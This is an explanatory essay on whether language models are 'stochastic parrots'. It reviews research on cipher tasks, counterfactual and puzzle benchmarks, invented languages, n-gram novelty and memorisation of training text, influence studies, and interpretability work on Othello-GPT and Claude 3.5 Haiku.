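McCoy and colleagues avoided the redescription fallacy by explaining how next-word prediction makes some tasks harder for a model than others. This made their description testable. It would have failed if GPT-4 had decoded "owl" as reliably as "own", or a shift of 2 as reliably as a shift of 3. Few people would have thought to test either comparison without reasoning from how the model was trained. A normal rot-13 benchmark would consist of normal sentences, and a model could do well on it but still mishandle unusual ones.

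This success doesn't confirm the whole parrot description. McCoy and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether language models capture meaning, and their argument doesn't depend on the answer. The first factor in their formula also matters as much as the second. GPT-4 recovered 13% of the shuffled sentences exactly, including the word order. Almost certainly nobody had written those sentences before, and ordinary text gives no reason to put the words in that order, so the answers must have come from the coded input. A program that only stitched together likely word sequences would have scored close to zero.

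That doesn't prove that GPT-4 had learned to count 13 places through the alphabet. Forum posts contain the coded forms of many common words ("time" becomes "gvzr"), and a model could decode a lot of text by remembering these pairs. McCoy and colleagues expected this sort of learning, and it would help explain why GPT-4 could handle rot-13 but not a shift of 12.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

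OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a good test of whether the pattern would last. If the pattern came only from next-word prediction, o1's extra training in reasoning might have removed it.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 had only partly overcome its sensitivity to answer probability. On shift ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was also sensitive to answer probability in the other three tasks they used for this comparison.

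The gap between common and rare tasks, however, had nearly vanished. o1 was right 100% of the time when joining the first letters of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters. But scores so close to the maximum can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", which forced the model to compare later letters. o1 then did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was a probable sentence, but worse with 12 when it wasn't.

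OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens the model used, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. The model used more tokens for improbable answers in all four tasks. It also used far more for second letters than for first letters, even though it was almost always right in both cases. However, the number of tokens hardly differed within three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks.

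A reasoning model still writes its reasoning one probable token at a time, so the bias toward probable text could survive. McCoy and colleagues add that a model may also be more likely to produce a line of reasoning if it ends in a plausible answer. They suggest letting the model run program code for such tasks, since a program that shifts letters works the same way whether the result is "owl" or "own". A deployed system with a code tool might therefore show no such bias on ciphers, even if the model inside it still has it.

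### Counterfactual tasks

Other researchers reached a similar result by changing the assumptions behind a familiar task. In the programming language Python, the first item in a list has the number 0, so item 1 of the list "a, b, c" is "b". If the prompt states that numbering starts at 1, item 1 is "a". Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared standard tasks with such "counterfactual" versions. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), there were 11 tasks, and the models included GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, a Google model. The survey writes a task as a function

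f_w: X → Y

which turns an input from X into an output in Y, given a set of assumptions w about the world. The experimenter keeps f and the input the same and changes only w.

The models did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Wu and colleagues added questions to check whether the models had misunderstood the new assumption. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly and still did worse on the task.

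The results don't fit either option in the title, reasoning or reciting, very well. A model that only recited would answer "b" whatever numbering the prompt specified, and would always fail the changed version, but in most cases the models did better than chance. A drop in accuracy also isn't enough to show that a model had no general procedure, because an experienced programmer used to counting from 0 would presumably slip now and then too.

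McCoy and colleagues regard these results as a special case of their own. Counterfactual tasks are rare, and the models do badly on rare tasks even when there is no standard version to recite. GPT-4 could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, but it could not multiply by 7/5 and add 31, although nobody thinks of the second formula as a departure from the first. Their explanation covers more cases than a choice between reasoning and reciting, and it allows for differences of degree.

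### Changed numbers and long puzzles

Two studies from Apple made the argument famous outside the field. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models tended to be less accurate when the numbers changed, even though the solution steps stayed the same. Accuracy fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. One question about how many kiwis somebody had picked mentioned that five of them were rather small, and some models subtracted the five.

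The first result is easy to overrate. A model that gets 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three percentage points, so a drop of two or three points on one new set may be due to chance. Larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder. The kiwi result is stronger evidence, but pupils learn to expect every detail in an exam question to matter, so a reader might take the remark as a hint that small kiwis don't count. Giving the same questions to people would settle this, as with GPT-4 and the owl.

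*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy dropped to zero, even when the prompt explained the method. They also began to reason less as the puzzles approached that size.

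Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with a Claude model listed as co-author. He pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which invalidates the study's scoring of those puzzles as failures. He also argued that the models reached their output limits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzles because they had to write out every move. This is true with 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. But the models also failed with 10 disks, which take only 1,023 moves and fit within the limits, and they often made their first mistake after about a hundred moves.

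However, the scoring explains some of the collapse. A single wrong move makes the whole solution count as a failure, so a small drop in accuracy per move can look like a sudden loss of ability. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 10 disks without a mistake in 36% of attempts, while one with 99% accuracy will do so in about 3 attempts out of 100,000.

Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. This shows that they can express the solution when they don't have to list every move. It is poor evidence against the parrot description, though, because the program is a standard textbook exercise, so following the instruction and reproducing familiar text would again produce the same output.

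### Invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Vermont, is the most direct attempt to set instructions against familiar text patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues described the rules of invented languages to several models and asked them to write or translate. They chose the rules so that a correct output would look very unlike ordinary text.

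They target what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that a model's behaviour can be explained by which tokens tend to occur together, surface-level syntax and similar patterns of symbols. They used five settings: GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, OLMo 2 (whose developers publish its training text), and Llama 3. Llama 3 was a base model, and the others had been post-trained. Each setting produced 50 outputs for each of the seven rules, at a temperature of 0.7. The preprint is the first of two planned parts.

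The simplest experiment uses three prompts to test pairs of letters that hardly ever occur in English, like "qx". The first prompt asks for a short story and doesn't mention the pairs. The second lists the pairs but asks for an ordinary English story. The third presents the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asks for a story in that language. The researchers measured the share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list. If the pairs turned up only because the model had just seen them, the second and third prompts should produce similar shares.

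These are the medians for all the text that each setting produced:

| Setting | Pairs not mentioned | Pairs listed, English story | Pairs as a new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 (base model) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The 7.6% figure is low because Qwen3 reasons in English before it writes the story. After Zimmerman and colleagues removed the reasoning and other extra text, Qwen3's median was 62.9%. With GPT-4o, each of the 50 stories in the new language had a larger share of rare pairs than any of the 50 English stories.

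In a second family of rules, the model writes English but follows each verb with an irrelevant one marked "-qw", as in "She opened boiled-qw the door". In one version of the prompt, the extra verb only has to be irrelevant. In the other, it should also feel random and not be closely related to the main verb. Neighbouring verbs in ordinary text tend to be related, so the stricter prompt goes against a strong pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how related the verbs were by comparing their numerical representations. In all five settings, the verbs were less related under the stricter prompt.

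The hardest rules are for translation between two invented languages. In language A, the ending "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In language B, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. The verb comes last in A and in the middle in B. Mary spoke to her mother, which in A is

Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw

and the correct translation into B is

Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary

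A model that copied the verb with its ending would put the conversation in the future. The word for "mother" is harder. The prompt gives B's word for John's grandfather, "vfmqimqiJohn" ("he-before-before-John"), and the meaning of "px" ("she"). From these, the model has to work out that Mary's mother is "she-before-Mary".

All five settings came closer to the right answer than random character strings did. Another rule requires an answer in digits and punctuation marks that appear nowhere in the prompt. The median similarity to the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning on, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. With reasoning on, Qwen3 occasionally matched the answer exactly.

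### Does the study refute the strong parrot hypothesis?

Zimmerman and colleagues say it does, and describe their evidence as an existence proof. The hypothesis is that surface patterns suffice, so one clear case where they don't is enough to refute it, however often the models fail elsewhere. This logic is sound, but it also means the study gives little idea of how often a model will follow an unusual rule, which the owner of the kettle shop would want to know.

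They formulated the hypothesis themselves, and they acknowledge that they are testing a claim people often take "stochastic parrot" to imply, not the phrase itself. Bender regards the phrase as a metaphor, so she could accept all their results. The paper's title claims more, since it denies that language models are stochastic parrots without saying in which sense.

In the experiment with letter pairs, a copying error made two of the three wordings for the second condition identical. Zimmerman and colleagues have collected corrected data for the second part. The error is unlikely to matter much for GPT-4o, where the gap is from 0.2% to 57%. Zimmerman and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts for the second and third conditions differ in other ways, so they can't attribute the whole gap to the change of instruction. The measure is also lenient, because a model that only copied the list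 would score close to 100% without writing a story in any language.

The hypothesis could still explain GPT-4o's behaviour if the link between a request and the kind of text that follows it counts as a surface pattern. In ordinary text, too, a request for a story in a strange language tends to come before strange words, and a request for an English story before English ones. But this pattern depends on what the request means for the use of the list, not on which tokens stand near each other, since both prompts contain the same rare pairs. Zimmerman and colleagues similarly argue that if patterns at any level of abstraction are allowed, then everything a model does is pattern matching and there is nothing left to test.

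The evidence is weakest for the base model. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is inadequate even for base models, and they say that their strongest argument would come from a purely predictive model. Yet for Llama the difference between the second and third conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). If one output is drawn at random from each of these conditions, the one in the new language has the larger share of rare pairs about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Llama did use more rare pairs in the third condition than in the first, but possibly because it had seen them in the prompt.

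Llama's choice of verbs changed in the requested direction, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that it ignored the instruction. Its translations are less convincing evidence because they were compared with random characters, and a model that merely copied parts of the prompt might well have beaten that baseline. A fairer comparison would be with the original sentence, or with a translation that keeps the wrong endings.

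This matters because the 2021 paper was mainly about systems trained only to predict text. The models in the other four settings had all received training that rewards following instructions. Their results are strong evidence that surface statistics aren't enough to explain such models, and the occasional exact translations are the hardest results to explain that way. The study offers only some evidence about base models. A good next step would be to test the letter pairs on a stronger base model than Llama 3.

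### Probability and rules in one system

GPT-4o's three medians show both effects. Listing the rare pairs in a prompt that asked for ordinary English raised their share from 0% to 0.2%, and Zimmerman and colleagues found an effect of this kind in every setting. A system that responded only to the instruction wouldn't have shown this effect. Telling the model to use the pairs raised their share further, to 57%, which exposure alone can't explain.

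The translation results fit this pattern too. Models did worse as the answers moved further from familiar spelling and punctuation, although the rules that used digits were not obviously more complicated than those that used letters. Zimmerman and colleagues call their comparisons of difficulty exploratory, partly because they scored different rules in different ways. But they also conclude that models can follow unusual rules while still being strongly influenced by familiar text, and they cite McCoy and colleagues, who observed the same thing.

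A model can follow rules and reproduce probable text at the same time, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two it does. McCoy and colleagues multiply the two in their formula. The better a model has learned what the instruction requires, the less the probability of the answer matters. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 recited Hamlet. With rot-13, it got half of the ordinary sentences right and wrote "own" for "owl". When o1 joined the second letters of words, it made almost no mistakes, and the only sign that the task was still the harder one was the number of tokens it used. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but anyone can repeat the comparisons.

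The formula may also explain the kettle assistant's mistake. Shops often give customers 30 days to return something and hardly ever give them 17, so "30 days" may have been the same sort of error as "own". The owner could test this by asking the same question 200 times with 17 days in her terms and 200 times with 30. If the explanation is right, the assistant will make more mistakes with 17, and most of its wrong answers will be common periods such as 14 or 30 days. If it makes no mistakes with either period, the task is too easy to test the explanation, and she should try terms in which the period depends on the price of the kettle. If it makes mistakes equally often with both, she will have to look for another cause.

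## How much of the output is copied from training text

When a test uses an invented language, the answer is very unlikely to appear in the model's training text. Researchers who have the training text can check for copying more directly by searching it for the model's output. This tests whether the model is a "parrot" in the most literal sense, a program that repeats text it was trained on.

### Counting new sequences

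An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. To measure how much of an output is new, researchers cut it into all its overlapping n-grams and look for each one in the training text:

n-gram novelty = n-grams in the output that the training text lacks / all n-grams in the output

Suppose a model's entire training text is "the kettle is on the stove and the lid is on the table", each word is one token, and the model writes "the lid is on the stove".

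| n | n-grams in the output | Absent from the training text | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 ("lid is on the stove") | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every run of four words comes from the training text, but the whole sentence is new. Its claim is also new, since in the training text the lid is on the table. A novelty score therefore means little without n, the number of words in each run checked. Almost any text looks copied at n = 2 and original at n = 30, so the useful comparison is with human writing at the same n.

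### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through the whole training text for every n-gram would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved this with a suffix array, an alphabetical list of all the endings of a text. The kettle text has 13 words and therefore 13 endings. The first five in alphabetical order are:

1. and the lid is on the table
2. is on the stove and the lid is on the table
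3. is on the table
4. kettle is on the stove and the lid is on the table
5. lid is on the table

Endings that start with the same words are next to each other, so "is on the" occurs exactly twice, at entries 2 and 3. "Lid is on the stove" would belong between entries 4 and 5. It isn't there, but entry 5 shares its first four words, so the longest match has four words. The computer stores only the position where each ending starts. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so searching 4.6 trillion endings takes about 42 comparisons.

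Infini-gram covers 5 trillion tokens. For one collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took about two days to build and fills 10 terabytes, and the program counts an n-gram in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this index to compare a chatbot's replies with everything its developers trained it on. For the largest OLMo 2 model, that is 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training data. Checking a reply of about 450 tokens takes four and a half seconds. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", from the model's story in the style of Tolkien, to fan fiction about hobbits. It also matched a line from the model's correct solution to a competition problem, calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten (210), to the post-training data.

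Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output. For example, anyone who knows the formula would write much the same line about 210, so a model's output would match a document whether the model had copied the line or worked it out.

### How new the output is

In 2021, McCoy and colleagues published RAVEN, a set of tests for whether a model's text is novel or copied from its training text. They applied it to GPT-2 and three smaller networks. The models' text was less novel than human text in small-scale structure, such as which words depend on each other, but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. However, the models sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

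*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, a 2024 study by William Merrill and colleagues, examined the Pythia models, whose training text is public. Sequences of more than four tokens were less often new in the models' text than in human text, while shorter ones were more often new. Larger models produced less novel text. The two studies reached different results on longer stretches of text, but they used different models, training texts and human comparisons, so the reason is unclear.

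The sampling method also affects copying. Liu and colleagues found that when a version of Llama 2 always chose the most likely token, its text had longer matches with a public text collection than human writing did. When it drew at random from only the most likely tokens, the matches were about as long as in human writing. A claim about how much a model copies should therefore state the sampling method.

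Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied ordinary use by asking chat models from four companies for stories, tutorials, reviews and other common kinds of text. They measured what share of the output lay in runs of at least 50 characters that also occur on the web. The average ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Encyclopedia-style articles averaged more than 27%, and stories far less. Long matches were rare, with about one output in 40 containing a match of 100 characters and about one in 10,000 containing a match of 1,000.

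Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so some of these matches are stock phrases. Some of the overlap also comes from memorization, since news articles about events before the end of a model's training had almost twice as much overlap as articles about later events.

The median overlap was zero in the comparable texts by people. These were Reddit posts and IMDb film reviews, which people often write casually, while chatbots write the kind of polished prose found on many websites, so the difference in overlap may partly be due to style. Some people also copied far more than any model did, and plagiarised reviews raised the human average for film reviews to more than 7%.

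### Whole books in the parameters

A low average can hide wholesale copying. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. For each 100-token stretch of a book, they calculated how likely a model was to continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50:

p = P(w₅₁ | w₁, …, w₅₀) × … × P(w₁₀₀ | w₁, …, w₉₉)

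If a model gave every correct token in a 50-token stretch a probability of 90%, the probability p of it producing the whole stretch would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a stretch as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. To check that a stretch couldn't reach this threshold by chance, they tested books published after the models' training. In one such novel, p was below one in a thousand trillion for every stretch except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

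Most models hadn't memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages taken at random from the collection that contained the books, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. No model had memorised more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta. A single figure for how much a model has memorised is therefore not useful, and a testable description has to name the book.

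Commercial chatbots can also reproduce long passages of their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering between 4% and 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from each of four chatbots, though most of the experiments with other books yielded 10% of the text or less.

Searches for exact matches miss some copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a model that had no chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing it with at most five small edits.

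### Predicting by looking things up

A searchable text collection can serve as a language model. A program finds the longest passage at the end of the text so far that also occurs in the collection, and predicts whatever came next there. With the kettle text, it would continue "I think the lid is on the" with "table".

Liu and colleagues tested how well a program could predict human-written documents by looking up the preceding text in a collection of 360 billion tokens. They had first removed documents from the collection that overlapped too much with the test documents. The program gave the correct next token a probability of more than half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a program that looked back at most four tokens. Since lookup alone can predict almost half the tokens in these documents, some overlap with existing text is normal in any writing, and finding it in a model's output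 doesn't show that the model works by lookup.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how well rules of this kind predict a transformer's output. He trained a small transformer on simple children's stories and wrote nearly 400 rules, each using up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can keep a token, ignore it or let any token stand in its place. For example, the transformer's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play". A rule that matches a full stop, any one token and then "loved to" also predicted "play". The transformer's top prediction was the same as the best rule's 79% of the time, and 68% of the time in a similar experiment on Wikipedia.

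These figures support the parrot description less than they seem to, because Nguyen picked the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the transformer had predicted. With hundreds of rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. A single rule, fixed in advance, that used the longest match of up to seven tokens agreed only 56.7% of the time. A testable description should be judged by this lower figure, because someone could have used that rule to predict the transformer's choice. Nguyen calls his rules descriptions and not explanations, since he can't say beforehand which rule will fit.

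He also tracked the transformer's predictions during training. They first moved closer to the rules that use up to four tokens of context and later moved away from them, but kept getting closer to the rules that use six or seven. This is more evidence that very short stretches of text aren't enough to account for a trained model's predictions.

### Which documents an answer depends on

If a model gives the right answer to (7 − 4) × 7, a search may find "7 − 4 = 3" in thousands of documents without showing whether any of them mattered. Influence studies ask what would have happened if a document had been missing:

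influence of a document ≈ log P(answer, trained with the document) − log P(answer, trained without it)

Retraining a model once for every document is impossible in practice, so researchers estimate each document's effect from how the parameters would shift if that document were given slightly more or less weight in training.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared in those documents twice with the smaller model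 and never with the larger.

The most influential documents for mathematical questions often showed a method. For all 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line between two points, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave the formula or a program for it. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents in this way.

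This suggests that the models had learned how to calculate slopes, and it is much better evidence of that than a count of n-grams. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the intermediate steps, and those documents weren't influential. The study also covers only simple mathematics that the models could already do reliably, and leaves out the influence of post-training. Ruis and colleagues say it doesn't show that models never retrieve an answer when they seem to reason.

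### Repetition and remix

Most of what language models write in ordinary use is not copied from their training text. In the study by Aerni and colleagues, on average about 85% or more of each model's output was not part of any 50-character match with the text searched. The true share is somewhat lower because the search didn't cover all the training text, but long matches were so rare that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

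A model is also too small to contain a copy of all its training text. The training text of the largest OLMo 2 model would take up about 9 terabytes at two bytes per token, while its 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text wouldn't fit. This doesn't prove that the outputs are new, since a model could still reproduce the text it has stored, as Llama 3.1 70B can with the first Harry Potter novel.

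None of this counts against Bender's own reading of "stochastic parrot", which allows for sentences that nobody has written before. She expects models to recombine pieces of existing text, as in "the lid is on the stove".

The claim that a model's output is a remix of its training text becomes testable if someone specifies how large the copied pieces are. A defender might say that most of the output consists of copied pieces at least ten tokens long, and researchers could check this for any model with public training text. If the pieces can be single tokens, every text is a remix, including GPT-4o's stories full of "qx", so calling a model's output a remix doesn't distinguish it from other text.

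How the model chooses the pieces remains in dispute. According to the 2021 paper, it chooses them haphazardly, by probability and without reference to meaning. Counting n-grams can't show whether this is true, because "the lid is on the stove" could come from a program that shuffles phrases or from a person looking at a stove. The influence study provides better evidence. If documents about slopes help a model calculate a slope from numbers that don't appear in them, the model is reusing a method. Calling that a remix of methods would be a very different claim from the 2021 paper's claim about word forms.

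### Novelty above the level of wording

N-gram novelty measures only whether the wording is new, so a story with an old plot in entirely new words would score as original, and a new argument made of common phrases would score as copied.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how far the measure agrees with expert readers. They paid 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages by people and by language models. An expression counted as creative if it was original, made sense on its own and fitted its context. More novel expressions were more likely to be creative, but the writers judged only about 9% of the most novel quarter to be creative. "He tended at cloud finger" is probably new, but it makes no sense. One writer praised "Even when you're here, you're not here", though it consists of very common sequences. In text by the two OLMo models, more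 novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, but human text showed no such effect.

One remedy is to combine novelty with quality. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) scores an output by the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

If originality and quality are both measured from 0 to 1, nonsense with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0 gets a combined score of 0, and so does a flawless copy. The combined score can still treat a paraphrase as original, because the measure of originality depends on n-grams.

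A search for exact wording can easily miss copied code if the variables have been renamed, even though the program still does the same thing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets of more than 15, because each new name interrupts the match. Exact searches can also miss copied prose, especially when it has been translated. In the influence study, the answers to factual questions often appeared in documents in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese, which a search for the English wording would have missed.

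To measure novelty of content, researchers would need to represent texts so that a paraphrase, a translation and the original all come out close together. They would then have to search the training text for close neighbours and decide how close counts as the same idea. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) does something similar for single words, measuring how far the slang meaning a model gives an existing word is from the old meaning. The distance between two plots or two proofs would be harder to measure. Researchers would also need to compare models with people, since most human ideas aren't new either.

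### Why the method needs open training text

Researchers can show that a model's output overlaps with existing text by finding one matching page, but to show that a sentence is new to the model, they have to search everything it was trained on. They can't do this for most commercial models because the companies don't disclose the training text. Aerni and colleagues searched 10 terabytes of web pages instead, and they describe their overlap figures as lower bounds.

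Anyone can download Llama 3.1's parameters, but its training text isn't public, so a sentence missing from public collections may still have been in it. The OLMo and Pythia models are more useful for this research because their developers have released the training text as well. Saakyan and colleagues therefore based their main study on OLMo and included GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 only in a small follow-up. However, OLMo and Pythia are much weaker than the leading commercial models, and a stronger model might copy more or less than they do.

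Tasks that no existing text could contain, such as translation between invented languages, require no search but cover only a tiny part of what people ask models to do. The companies could also search their training text themselves, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full text. A company could then publish novelty figures without releasing the text, though outsiders would have to trust the figures.

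## Evidence from inside the networks

A search of the training text can show that a sentence is new, but not how the model produced it. Anyone who has the model's parameters can look for an answer inside the network by recording every number calculated between the prompt and the output, but it is hard to find out what those numbers represent.

### Probes and interventions

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token of the text. Each of its layers uses these lists to compute new values and adds them to the lists. At the start, the list for "kettle" holds little more than which token it is. After the last layer, the network turns the list into probabilities for the next token.

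A probe is a small program that tries to read some quantity from the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a network keeps track of whether the kettle in a story is hot. They run the network on thousands of stories, label the activations from each one "hot" or "cold", and train the probe to predict the labels. If it also predicts the right labels for new stories, the activations contain information about the kettle. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations x₁ to xₙ for each label,

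score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and picks the label with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network and can detect more complicated patterns.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. A nonlinear probe may also compute that information itself. The moves of a board game determine where every piece stands, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from a network that stored only the moves. To check for this, researchers apply the same kind of probe to a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing.

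An intervention tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. Researchers change the activations partway through a calculation, for example from a pattern that represents "hot" to one that represents "cold", and let the network continue. If the output changes as they predicted, the network probably relies on what they changed. An intervention therefore provides stronger evidence than a probe, which shows only a correlation.

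### A board game learned from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. It uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

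Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next one. The training data included no description of the board, such as which squares are adjacent, or of the discs' colours. After training, the network's top choice in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

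The model hadn't simply memorised the games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy on games that never began with one of them, C5. In games that did begin with C5, that copy's top choice of move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got about 20% of the squares wrong. The best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so most of the structure the probe relied on evidently came from the network's training.

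Li and colleagues intervened by altering the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat this at several layers, because later layers could still use information from before the change. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If N moves were legal on the edited board, the researchers compared them with the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Over 1,000 tests, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move included means a legal one missed, so errors come in pairs, and at least 94% of the tests must have had none.

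Another 1,000 tests used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. With the edit, the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without it. This result is the hardest to explain by familiar sequences, because no training game could have contained these positions.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can recover the board from Othello-GPT if it labels squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of by colour. This probe was right 99.6% of the time, while a linear probe for the colours reached only 75%. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule about trapping discs is the same for both when stated in terms of "my discs" and "your discs". Li and colleagues, whose linear probes had failed, thought that the network's representation of the board was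 essentially nonlinear. A failed probe can therefore mean that the researchers have described the quantity differently from the way the network encodes it.

This also made editing much simpler. To turn a disc into "mine", the researchers added a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer:

new activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine"

where α sets the strength of the change. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed the owner of a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

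The board only partly explains how the network chooses moves. If the network always computed the board first, a probe should find the correct board in an earlier layer than the correct moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the moves in an earlier layer than the board. Few squares are empty by then, and many of those are legal moves, so simpler rules about a square and its neighbours may be enough. But editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network probably uses both methods.

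The result holds across several networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal states to the board without labelled examples.

### Capitals, rhymes and sums in a commercial model

With Othello, researchers know in advance what to look for. With a chatbot they don't, and a single number in its activations usually plays a part in many unrelated things. One tool for this problem is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

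activations ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

where nearly all the a's are zero for any given token. The directions f are called features. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active, and may find, for instance, that it responds to mentions of Texas.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a related tool with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024 by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers diagrammed which features influence which others as the model produces an answer. The diagrams describe an approximate copy of the model, so the researchers treated them as hypotheses and tested them by intervening in the original.

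In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have produced this answer just because Dallas and Austin often occur together in text. The diagram showed features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, although the diagram also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

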